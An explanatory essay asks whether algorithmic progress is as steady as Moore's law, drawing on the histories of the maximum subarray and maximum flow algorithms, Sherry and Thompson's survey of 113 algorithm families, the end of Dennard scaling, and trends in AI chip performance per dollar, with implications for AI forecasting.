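# Algorithmic Progress and Moore's Law: Irregular Breakthroughs or a Dependable Trend?

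## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Computers get more done each decade because of hardware progress and algorithmic progress. Hardware progress means that machines do more computation per second or per dollar. Algorithmic progress means that new methods reach the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same amount. Hardware progress was fairly regular for about half a century. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people also use the name loosely for the steady growth in computer speed that came with it.

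A company planning its computer purchases in 1990 could therefore form a fair idea of the chips of 2000. Intel had forecast in 1989 that they would have 50 million transistors, run at 250 megahertz and execute 700 million instructions per second. Yu (1996), the head of Intel's microprocessor products, revisited the forecast in *The Future of Microprocessors*. He lowered the transistor count to 40 million, which he attributed to the cost of large chips rather than any technical limit, and raised the speed to 2,400 million instructions per second. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, explained that Intel had made the forecast by extrapolating twenty years of data, and conceded that the company had "clearly underestimated" the gains in speed. A buyer who trusted the trend would have been nearly right about transistors but, on Yu's revised figures, would have underestimated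 speed by a factor of more than three.

Algorithms for a given problem have no such line to extend. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, trace the history of the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of neighbouring entries with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a slow solution. Two faster ones followed within two years, and a still faster one in 1982. Someone who knew the first three solutions in 1979 could not have worked out from them when the fourth would come.

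Contrasts like this one underlie a common argument about what happens when chips stop improving on schedule. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) made a much sharper version of it than most in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, published in *Science*. They separate the "Bottom" of computing, meaning semiconductor physics and chip fabrication, from the "Top", meaning software, algorithms and hardware design. They argue that future gains will have to come from the Top, but expect them to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

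An example of wasteful software helps explain that expectation. It comes from *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, an account of the paper by MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory behind it. Programmers often save time by adapting a program written for a broader task. If each adaptation is 80 percent as efficient as custom code, twenty layers of them leave a program about a hundred times less efficient than it could be. A team that strips out the layers can get that speed-up only once, because the waste is then gone. The next gain has to come from somewhere else and will probably take more effort.

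Leiserson and colleagues were writing about the whole of the Top. Applied to algorithms alone, the argument contains three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Advances arrive irregularly, at moments nobody can schedule.
2. Most problems have seen only a few generations of algorithms.
3. No dependable trend exists that a forecaster could extend into the future.

The last of these matters most to a forecaster, and it does not follow from the other two. Advances on any one problem might be rare and come at random, yet total progress across many problems, or across the many parts of a large program, could still be steady.

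Some researchers have found that algorithms improve steadily. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that improvements in fields from chess to factoring tended to form "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that measured progress in different fields is often equivalent to doubling the available computing power every one to two years, although some fields stagnate.

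### Algorithms, families and generations

An algorithm is a step-by-step method that takes an input and produces an answer. A problem family is all the algorithms that solve one defined problem. For example, Sherry and Thompson count 18 algorithms in the family that sorts a list by comparing its entries. An algorithm generation is an algorithm that replaces its predecessors as the best for its problem.

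Computer scientists usually judge which algorithm is best by its running-time growth rate, which describes how the number of steps grows with the input size n. They write it as O(n), O(n²) and so on, dropping constant factors and smaller terms, so a method needing 0.5(n² + n) steps counts as O(n²). They normally use the worst case, the input of size n that takes the most steps. Sherry and Thompson, who surveyed 113 algorithm families, count an algorithm as an advance only if it improves this worst-case growth rate. An algorithm with a better growth rate can still be slower on small inputs if the dropped constant is large.

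The four generations of maximum subarray algorithms show what such an advance consists of. The 1977 method adds up every run separately. A list of n entries has about n²/2 runs, and adding one up takes as many as n additions, so the work grows as n³. Grenander's own improvement keeps a running total as the end of the run moves along, which avoids the repeated adding and reduces the growth rate to n². Shamos then split the list in half, looked for the best run in each half and the best run across the middle, and treated each half the same way. The halving produces about log₂ n levels (log₂ n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1), and each level takes about n steps, so the total is about n·log n. Kadane's 1982 method goes through the list once, in about n steps. At each entry it keeps only the best run that ends there, which is either the best run ending at the previous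 entry with the new entry added, or the new entry alone.

On a list of a million numbers, a machine that does a billion steps a second would take about 32 years, 17 minutes, 0.02 seconds and 0.001 seconds to run these four methods, ignoring constants. Later in 1982, Gries published another method that also needs about n steps. Sherry and Thompson don't count it as an improvement because its growth rate only equals Kadane's.

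No later algorithm can improve on this growth rate, because it matches the problem's lower bound, a proof that every algorithm for the problem needs at least a stated number of steps. Any correct method for maximum subarray has to read all n entries, because an entry it skipped might have been large enough to change the answer. Sorting by comparison also has a lower bound. A list of n different entries can be in any of n! orders (n! is n × (n−1) × … × 1), and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so telling all the orders apart takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows as n·log n. A long period without improvement in an algorithm family can therefore mean that the growth rate cannot be improved, but it can also mean that the problem is hard or that researchers have lost interest, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

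Measured progress also depends on which algorithms count as part of a family. Sherry and Thompson include only exact algorithms, which guarantee the optimal answer. This leaves out some large gains, such as those on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. According to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), solving one instance with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate algorithm can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantee a route at most one and a half times the shortest. Their survey of 118 problems describes progress "in waves": exact algorithms that run one step at a time peaked in the 1970s, parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, and approximate algorithms are still on the rise. Some apparent slowdowns within a family may therefore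 reflect researchers moving to a neighbouring one, though the order of the waves does not prove that this was the cause.

### How large one step is

Shamos's advance, from n² steps to n·log n, makes a convenient worked example. With constants ignored, the speed-up is the old number of steps divided by the new:

n² ÷ (n·log₂ n) = n ÷ log₂ n

This ratio keeps growing with n. The last column of the table shows how long hardware would take to deliver the same speed-up if computer speed doubled every two years.

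| Input size n | Steps before (n²) | Steps after (n·log₂ n) | Speed-up | Hardware equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100-fold | 13 years |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000-fold | 31 years |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | about 30 billion | about 33-million-fold | 50 years |

The whole gain arrives on the day someone finds the method. The best growth rate for the problem stays the same until that day and then remains at the new level, possibly for good. Sherry and Thompson contrast this with hardware, which improved smoothly, while algorithms saw "large, but infrequent improvements".

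The table also shows that the size of an advance depends on the problem size, n, as well as on the algorithm. The same discovery would be a decent improvement for a user with a thousand records and equivalent to half a century of hardware progress for a user with a billion. Sherry and Thompson found a similar spread in nearest-neighbour search, the problem of finding the stored item closest to a given one, where the improvement was 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4-million-fold for a hundred million. Any annual rate of improvement for an algorithm family therefore depends on the choice of n.

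### Three meanings of "regular"

The word "regular" is also ambiguous. It can mean that advances come at roughly equal intervals, that each advance multiplies performance by about the same factor, or that the total gain over a period such as a decade is close to what a forecaster would have predicted, regardless of the timing and size of the individual advances.

Maximum subarray improved irregularly in both timing and size. Its improvements came in a cluster and then after a gap of about three years, and for a list of a million numbers they sped up the computation by factors of a million, then 50,000, then 20. Timing can also be regular when size is not, as when a software company releases a new version every spring but one version is twice as fast and the next hardly different. The total may be predictable even if neither timing nor size is. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn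 down next year or how bad any one fire will be, but it can predict the year's total claims rather well because it covers many houses and their fires are mostly independent. Whether total algorithmic progress is similarly predictable depends on how many separate advances contribute to it and whether a few of them dominate. Conversely, regular improvements may not continue. An algorithm family could improve by the same factor every five years for two decades, then reach its lower bound and stop.

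Steadiness in size also depends on the unit of measurement. Grace gives the example of a chess program that repeatedly doubles in speed. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating, the standard score of playing strength, rises linearly.

It would be unfair to expect algorithms to improve more regularly than chips did. Intel's 1989 forecast was close on transistors and far off on speed, yet planners still found Moore's law worth planning around. The test for algorithms should likewise be whether extending the past record would have predicted an important quantity accurately enough to be useful.

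### Why AI forecasters need an answer

AI forecasters often work with effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a reference date. If a developer trains with four times the computation and algorithms have become three times as efficient, effective compute has grown twelvefold. A forecast of effective compute therefore depends on algorithmic progress as well as chips and spending. The forecaster has to assume something about whether algorithms improve steadily or through irregular breakthroughs.

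*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how effective compute translates into a "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The model uses an equation from the economics of ideas, in which the algorithmic multiplier's growth depends on how much computation goes into experiments and how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. A slowdown in computation therefore both shrinks training runs and slows the search for better algorithms. The equation also makes the multiplier grow smoothly, so if real advances come in occasional large steps, a forecast of this type could be right about the average over twenty years but badly wrong about any given three-year period.

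How wrong a forecast can be depends on the size of the steps. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case, a feedback loop in which better AI software speeds up the search for still better software until growth runs away to infinity at some date. Improvements arrive at random moments. Suppose the average starting pace is fixed at the equivalent of software doubling every four and a half months, and only the size of each improvement varies. With improvements of 1 percent each, the runaway date is on average about 17 months away, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of less than one month. With tenfold jumps, the average is about 25 months and the standard deviation about 16. These figures come from an idealised model and are not estimates for real AI systems, but they show that two histories with the same starting pace can differ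 enormously in how predictable they are.

Neural networks could resemble either of the two, and which one is an open empirical question. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ask whether their algorithms improve along "smooth, Moore's law-like trends" or in bursts between quiet periods, and whether the total gain comes from many small improvements or a few large ones. The answer affects forecast dates, and Grace points out that the size of jumps also bears on how abrupt a transition to very capable AI would be, and on whether a small group that happened on one large insight could gain a lasting lead over everyone else.

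The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on advanced AI, cautions that large conceptual breakthroughs are hard to predict by extrapolating past trends, because they are rare and data on them are scarce. The review adds that developers may have to adapt a new method to existing hardware and infrastructure before they can use it at scale. Some methods also show their full advantage only in large training runs, so small experiments can miss it. A sudden discovery may therefore take years to show up in working systems.

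## Why chip progress was regular, and where the regularity ended

Moore's law began when Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five points showing the number of components on a chip between 1959 and 1964 and extended the line to 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted that the number would double every year, from about 50 in 1965 to 65,000 ten years later. He was counting the components on the most economical chip. Putting more components on a chip spread its cost over more of them but also raised the chance that a defect would ruin the whole chip, so at any given time one number of components gave the lowest cost per component.

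Ten years later the annual doubling had held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth into its causes. The number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip on insulation and wiring. The newest memory chips already had so little unused space that he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four, and he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by about 1980. Larger chips and finer lines alone had given a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years, so his forecast was close to the old trend without the contribution from cleverness.

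Of the factors in Moore's breakdown, cleverness most resembles algorithmic progress, because it means arranging the same materials better. It had contributed more than larger chips or finer lines, but it was the first to run low. The regular progress of the following decades came mainly from making components smaller.

### What kept the trend steady

Chip engineers had one main quantity to improve, the feature size, which is roughly the width of the smallest lines on the chip. *CMOS 2.0* (2025), a paper on the future of chip scaling, attributes the pace of Moore's law essentially to this shrinking. If every length falls to 0.7 of its old value, a transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the same chip. Reducing the feature size also increased speed, because smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area, as Moore had pointed out in 1965.

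They also knew that smaller transistors would work. Production chips in 1975 had lines 5 micrometres wide, and Moore could point to individual transistors with features below one micrometre. The remaining task was to make them in huge numbers without defects, which he regarded as a matter of effort and money. Someone looking for a faster algorithm has no working example to copy, and a lower bound may rule the algorithm out.

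Each reduction still required inventions. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) lists several, from the flat "planar" transistor of 1959 to lasers that print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet light. Researchers demonstrated those lasers in 1982, but manufacturers did not deploy them until the 1990s, so a planner could see some of the next decade's technology already running in a laboratory. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper about genome data that uses chips as a comparison, describes the trend as a stack of overlapping S-curves, in which each invention improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and by then another has taken over.

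A new generation of chips also needs new printing machines, light-sensitive coatings and measuring instruments. These come mostly from different firms, and none is much use until the others are ready. From 1998 the industry worked from a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out what each generation would require and when. A supplier could start work years ahead, knowing that its customers and other suppliers were aiming at the same date. Earlier editions centred on Moore's law, but the final one, in 2016, started from the needs of applications such as smartphones and data centres.

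Chip sales paid for all this. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Over twenty years, that raises the cost 32-fold, while doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years raises it about a thousandfold. If the factory made as many chips as before, its cost per transistor fell to about a thirtieth of what it had been. People found new uses for the cheaper transistors, and the income from one generation of chips helped pay for the next factory.

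All of this made the trend steady over decades, though not from year to year. Burg and Ausubel found six waves of growth in the transistor density of the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, the number of transistors per square millimetre rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly changed for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years is a doubling every 2.7 years, close to the 33 months they got from a smooth exponential fitted to the years after 1973. The six-wave curve fits the data better than the smooth one, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameters. But the data come from only two related companies, and the method looked specifically for steep stretches followed by flat ones, so the exact number of waves is somewhat uncertain. A buyer could still rely on the trend when planning ten years ahead, but might have met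 a plateau if they needed a denser chip within three.

### How far the law fulfilled itself

A published forecast can become a target, and Moore came to see his own that way. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven quotes him as saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". Mollick (2006) traces how the law changed over time and argues that foreign competition established it as a fact in the industry. This could happen because a firm that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has to plan for the same or lose customers, and if every firm reasons like this, the expectation comes true. Mody, in *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, accepts that materials limited how fast the industry could learn to miniaturise, but argues that consumer demand and public statements about the proper pace of business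 also affected the speed.

The target cannot fully explain the regularity, though. Moore himself lowered it in 1975 for a technical reason, and a parallel trend began without any target. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) reports that the number of computations a machine can do per unit of energy doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1950s to 2010. Jonathan Koomey described this trend, now called Koomey's law, in 2010. It started more than a decade before Moore's article, on machines built from vacuum tubes. It seems likely that physics made rapid progress possible and that the shared target kept hundreds of firms moving at the same pace.

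### What each doubling cost

Keeping chip progress steady took a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated how much research went into Moore's law between 1971 and 2014. They divided the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold, while they assumed that transistor counts kept growing at a constant rate. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 percent a year. At that pace, the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep transistor counts growing at the same rate.

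The figure depends on what counts as relevant research. The most conservative version, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives an 8-fold rise. Counting only Intel and its competitor AMD gives a 352-fold rise, but Intel accounted for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so this number probably reflects Intel's growth more than the difficulty of the work.

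Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, questions whether the need for more researchers requires explanation. It calculates that chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and argues that doubling the density of such a chip naturally takes more people than doubling that of the original. This is an objection to measuring progress in percentages, and Bloom and colleagues largely accept it, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The disagreement makes little difference to a forecaster, because on either description density grew steadily only as research budgets kept growing, and anyone who extended the trend was assuming that they would continue to grow.

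### Where the trend broke

The number of transistors on a chip, the speed of a single processor, the computation per unit of energy and the price of a computation improved together until about 2005, when their rates of improvement began to diverge.

Speed stalled first, for a reason that goes back to a scaling law Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out in 1974. The law describes what happens when engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and operating voltage by the same factor. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Dividing the lengths and the voltage by 1.4 reduces C by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of 2, and allows f to rise by a factor of 1.4. The transistor then uses half the power. Since twice as many transistors fit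 in the same area, the chip runs 40 percent faster and gives off no more heat than before.

Around 2005, voltage stopped falling in proportion to transistor size. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) identifies two quantities that do not shrink in proportion to the transistor: the threshold voltage, which is needed to switch it on, and the leakage current, which flows even when it is off. Lowering the threshold increases the leakage, so engineers could not keep reducing both. The table shows the effects of one generation of shrinking with and without the fall in voltage, ignoring leakage.

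| Lengths divided by 1.4 | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With a fixed voltage, heat per unit of area rises as transistors shrink, even if clock speed stays the same. As a result, clock speeds stalled near 4 gigahertz, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Had they kept rising 1.4-fold every two years from 2005, they would have reached about 23 gigahertz by 2015. Growth in SPECint scores, a standard measure of single-processor speed on ordinary programs, slowed too. Designers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip, as *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) recounts. Extra cores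 help only programs that can divide up their work, so programs that must run their steps in sequence no longer gained much from a new computer.

Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. *Sustainable Computing* cites a revised analysis that puts the doubling time at 2.6 years from 2000 onwards, partly because Dennard scaling ended. At that pace, efficiency improves about 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 80-fold at the earlier pace. In *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the best supercomputer efficiency also doubles about every 2.6 years, from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023. There may not be many doublings left. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the practical floor for present transistor technology at around 0.1 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule).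 A chip that uses one picojoule per operation could therefore improve only tenfold, or a little over three doublings.

Transistor counts kept to their trend longer than other measures of chip progress. Burg and Ausubel find that miniaturisation has slowed since 2000. The last wave they identify took 9.5 years to run most of its course, compared with 5 to 7.5 years for earlier waves. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of possible successors to silicon, states more bluntly that Moore's law "no longer governs the modern transistor scaling". Chips still gain transistors, but doubling every two years is no longer a safe assumption.

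### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

The trend in the price of computation has held up best, at least for the specialised chips that train and run AI models. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. From sales records, Epoch AI calculated that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the faster rate comes from only three years of data and one big change of generation, the 2.5-year figure is probably safer for planning.

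Much of the improvement comes from specialisation. According to Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's P100 of 2016 does 9.3 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and its Blackwell Ultra of 2025 does 80 trillion, a doubling about every three years. On 16-bit numbers, speed rose about 130-fold, from 19 trillion to 2,500 trillion, because the newer chip has circuits dedicated to the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Chips also gain speed by working with less precise numbers, but this source of improvement can run low, as Moore's circuit cleverness did. Common AI formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains are gone.

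Estimates of how fast AI chips are becoming more energy efficient are less consistent. Epoch AI's overview gives an improvement of roughly 40 percent a year, which would mean doubling about every two years, but it also states a doubling time of 2.7 years. In its example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

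The total supply of AI computing power is growing faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Better value for money accounts for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves about 1.7 for growth in spending. Larger budgets therefore currently add somewhat more to the supply than better chips do.

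## How many generations algorithms have had: a survey of 113 problems

Chips improved on schedule partly because engineers kept reducing the same few dimensions. Algorithm designers have no common quantity to reduce, so their progress has to be measured problem by problem. Maximum flow has one of the longest records. The problem is to find how much can pass through a network from a source to a destination when every link has a limited capacity. According to *Maximum Flow Through a Network* (2023), Ted Harris, a mathematician at the research organisation RAND, and Frank Ross, a former army transport chief, formulated it in the 1950s while studying railways. People now use it for airline scheduling, internet traffic and matching applicants to jobs.

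### Maximum flow, 1956 to 2022

Most people date the first formal algorithm for network flow to 1956, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Achieve ‘Absurdly Fast’ Algorithm for Network Flow* (2022). Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson's method picks any route with spare capacity, sends as much as possible along it, and repeats until no such route remains. A poor early choice could block better routes, so after each round the method adds capacity in the reverse direction, which lets a later route cancel part of an earlier one. The number of rounds depends on the routes it picks. In the worst case the work grows as m·n·U, where m is the number of links, n the number of nodes they connect, and U the largest capacity.

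In 1969, Edmonds and Karp removed the factor U by always taking the route with the fewest links. A year later, Yefim Dinitz found a way to use all the shortest routes in one step. *A Survey on Exact Algorithms for the Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow*, by Cruz-Mejía and Letchford, lists 31 maximum-flow algorithms up to 2022, and the table shows eight of them. The table's last column gives the number of steps for a network with 100,000 nodes, a million links and capacities of up to a million, with all constants set to one. The last two counts are minimums because the growth rates omit further factors.

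| Year | Authors | Growth rate | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Ford and Fulkerson | m·n·U | 10¹⁷ |
| 1969 | Edmonds and Karp | m²·n | 10¹⁷ |
| 1970 | Dinitz | m·n² | 10¹⁶ |
| 1974 | Karzanov | n³ | 10¹⁵ |
| 1980 | Sleator and Tarjan | m·n·log n | 2 × 10¹² |
| 1998 | Goldberg and Rao | m·min(m^0.5, n^0.67)·log(n²/m)·log U | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 2021 | van den Brand and colleagues | (m + n^1.5)·log U, times powers of log n | at least 6 × 10⁸ |
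| 2022 | Chen and colleagues | m^(1+o(1))·log U | at least 2 × 10⁷ |

In this example, the work fell tenfold in 1970, tenfold again in 1974, about 600-fold in 1980, sixfold in 1998 and at most 400-fold in 2021. The algorithms also appeared at uneven intervals. Eighteen of the 31 date from 1969 to 1994, and only one, by Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao, appeared in the next 13 years. MIT News described a 2010 result as the first improvement in ten years on a problem for which new algorithms had once come out "once or twice a year".

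Most of the algorithms from around 1990 only reduced logarithmic factors, because running times were already close to a natural barrier of m·n. A flow can consist of about m separate routes with up to n − 1 links each, so a method that handles the routes one at a time may need m·n steps. Imai (1983) wrote that the best algorithm of the day "seems hard to beat" and that a better one would need an approach utterly different from Dinitz's. Goldberg and Robert Tarjan made the next advance in 1986 with such an approach, pushing surplus flow from node to node instead of along whole routes. But Goldberg and Rao built on Dinitz's method to break the m·n barrier in 1998.

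The longest stall was in reducing the exponent of m. On networks with low capacities, Ford and Fulkerson's method takes about m² steps and Dinitz's takes about m^1.5, as Shimon Even and Tarjan showed. Nobody got below 1.5 for 43 years. Progress resumed after Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng, working on a different problem, found a fast way in 2003 to calculate how electricity flows through a network of resistors. Researchers could then treat the links as wires, raise the resistance of those with little spare capacity, and recalculate until the current approached a maximum flow. Aleksander Mądry used this approach to reduce the exponent to about 1.43 in 2013, and others had reduced it to 1.33 by 2020. In 2022, Li Chen and five colleagues brought it almost to 1.

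On a network with a million links, ignoring constants and smaller factors, those three advances sped up the computation by factors of about 2.7, 3.7 and 100. The contrast is greater for networks with few links per node and arbitrary capacities. There the exponent fell from 1.5 to 1.497 in 2021 and to 1.483 in 2022, a total gain of 27 percent for a million links. The new algorithm then reduced the work by a further factor of about 800. Extending the trend in 2021 would have predicted a further gain of a few percent. Spielman, whose own work had opened the way, told Quanta Magazine that there had been "no good reason to believe we could do that".

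*Almost-Linear-Time Algorithms for Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow* describes the method of Chen and colleagues. Earlier electrical methods took relatively few steps, but each step required a calculation over the whole network. The new method takes about m steps, each of which only sends some flow around a single loop, chosen to bring the total closer to the optimum. To find a good loop quickly, the algorithm maintains a collection of spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect all the nodes without forming a loop. Adding one link to such a tree closes exactly one loop, so the algorithm has far fewer loops to consider. It also repairs the trees after each step instead of rebuilding them. The o(1) in the growth rate is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Reading the network already takes about m steps, so the exponent can be improved very little.

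Users have gained much less so far. Quanta Magazine reported that the speed-up appears only on networks far larger than those people work with, and Cruz-Mejía and Letchford call the algorithm "extremely complex". The original algorithm makes random choices and succeeds with high probability. According to *From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow* (2025), a later version achieves the same growth rate without random choices. The literature on maximum flow is now seventy years old and still growing, with *Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM* added in 2026.

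### What is typical

Few problems have attracted this much attention, so to find out how algorithms usually improve, Sherry and Thompson needed a sample that did not consist of famous successes. They point out that President Obama's science advisers said in 2010 that algorithms had improved far more than processors "in many areas", but gave data on only one kind of problem.

The survey covered 11 subfields, such as cryptography, databases and robotics, drawn from the computer science courses of 20 leading universities. For each subfield, the researchers chose one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They included a problem family if a textbook author had treated it as important and at least one research paper had addressed it directly, which excluded exercises that exist only for teaching. They then searched more than 1,137 papers for the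 algorithms in each family.

The survey covers 113 families with about eight algorithms each, or roughly 900 algorithms. Only 276 were the first in their family or improved the worst-case growth rate. The other seven in ten or so did not reduce the growth rate, although they may have been simpler, used less memory or run faster on typical inputs. Subtracting the 113 first algorithms from the 276 leaves 163 improvements, or 1.44 per family, so the average family has had two or three generations, counting the first, in up to eighty years.

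These figures support the claim that most problems have seen only a few generations of algorithms. Advances are also rare in any one year. Sherry and Thompson calculated the yearly chance that a family moves from one growth rate to another by dividing the moves that happened by the moves that could have happened, then averaging over the years from 1940 to 2019. A family at n³ had a 1.55 percent chance per year of moving to n², and a family at n² had a 0.5 percent chance of moving to n. At constant rates, the average wait would be about 65 years for the first move and 200 years for the second, but a larger share of families improved in the 1970s than in later decades.

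A family's starting point also matters. In 31 percent of families, the first algorithm had an exponential or factorial growth rate, such as 2ⁿ or n!, which usually makes even an input of size 100 hopeless. Another 50 percent started at n² or a higher power, and 19 percent started at n·log n or better. Some of the families that started with exponential or factorial growth improved enormously. One example is the problem of finding the optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking up stored items that puts frequently used ones where a search reaches them soonest. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes about n³ steps, and Hu and Tucker found one that takes about n·log n. Nobody has improved on that growth rate since, so all of this family's generations after the first came in 1971.

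### Yearly rates and the steps behind them

To compare families with each other and with hardware, Sherry and Thompson first divide the old number of steps by the new for an input of size n, as in the earlier example of Shamos's advance. The result, which they call the improvement, is the number of problems the new algorithm could solve in the time the old one took to solve one. They then convert it into an average yearly rate over t years:

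yearly rate = improvement^(1/t) − 1

For families older than 1940, some of which date to ancient Greece, the survey counts only the years since 1940, because otherwise centuries without computers would pull the average down to zero. It excludes three families whose growth rates had forms too different to compare, which leaves 110.

The survey measures hardware progress by the growth in SPECint scores between 1978 and 2017. An earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the total gain at 50,000-fold, which works out to about 32 percent a year.

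| Input size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only when n was about a trillion or more. For a million records, the typical algorithm improved by 15 percent a year, about half the 32 percent rate of processors. Over forty years, those rates compound to factors of about 270 and 67,000.

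Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, or more than elevenfold every year on average. Most of the families in this second group went from exponential growth to a power of n, as optimal search trees did. The yearly percentage has almost no meaning for them, because problems that had been too large to solve in practice became solvable all at once. With n = 1,000, going from 2ⁿ steps to n³ reduces the work by a factor of about 10²⁹², which gives an absurdly high yearly rate even when spread over the whole history of computing.

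Averages hide steps in more ordinary families too. Suppose an algorithm family goes fifty years with a single advance, which speeds it up a millionfold. Its average yearly rate is

1,000,000^(1/50) − 1 = 0.32

or 32 percent, the same as for hardware. A forecaster who trusted this rate would expect a thousandfold gain by year 25. The true figure at that point is either 1 or 1,000,000, depending on whether the discovery has happened, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of a thousand in one direction or the other. With a chip trend of the same average rate, the error at the halfway point would have been far smaller.

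The median family at n = 1 million may well owe its progress to a single advance. A family that existed in 1940 and improved once by 2019, from n² to n·log n, would have gained about 50,000-fold in 79 years. That averages 15 percent a year, the same as the median, even with no progress in 78 of those years. Sherry and Thompson describe this pattern as "large, but infrequent improvements".

The average also depends heavily on the years included. Algorithms for the maximum subarray problem improved by a factor of 10¹² for a list of a million numbers between 1977 and 1982. The average is a 250-fold gain per year over those five years, but 93 percent per year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019. Neither average would have helped anyone predict the next advance. The rate has been zero since 1982 and will stay zero because the best method has reached the lower bound.

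### How far the survey's choices affect the result

The first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method, which tries all the possibilities. This inflates measured progress, because the first better algorithm counts as a huge gain. In the maximum subarray family, Ulf Grenander's improvement on his own slow method accounts for a factor of a million. If the record had begun with his second method, the average rate of improvement to 2019 would have been 39 percent a year instead of 93. Conversely, a family whose first published algorithm was already good shows little progress.

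Another rule works in the other direction. Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential growth rate to another as no improvement, because large inputs remain out of reach either way. But such a move can make small inputs practical to solve. If the work falls from 2^(2n) steps to 2ⁿ, a problem with n = 40 takes 18 minutes instead of 38 million years on a machine that does a billion steps a second. Some of the families in the half with little or no gain may have had advances like this.

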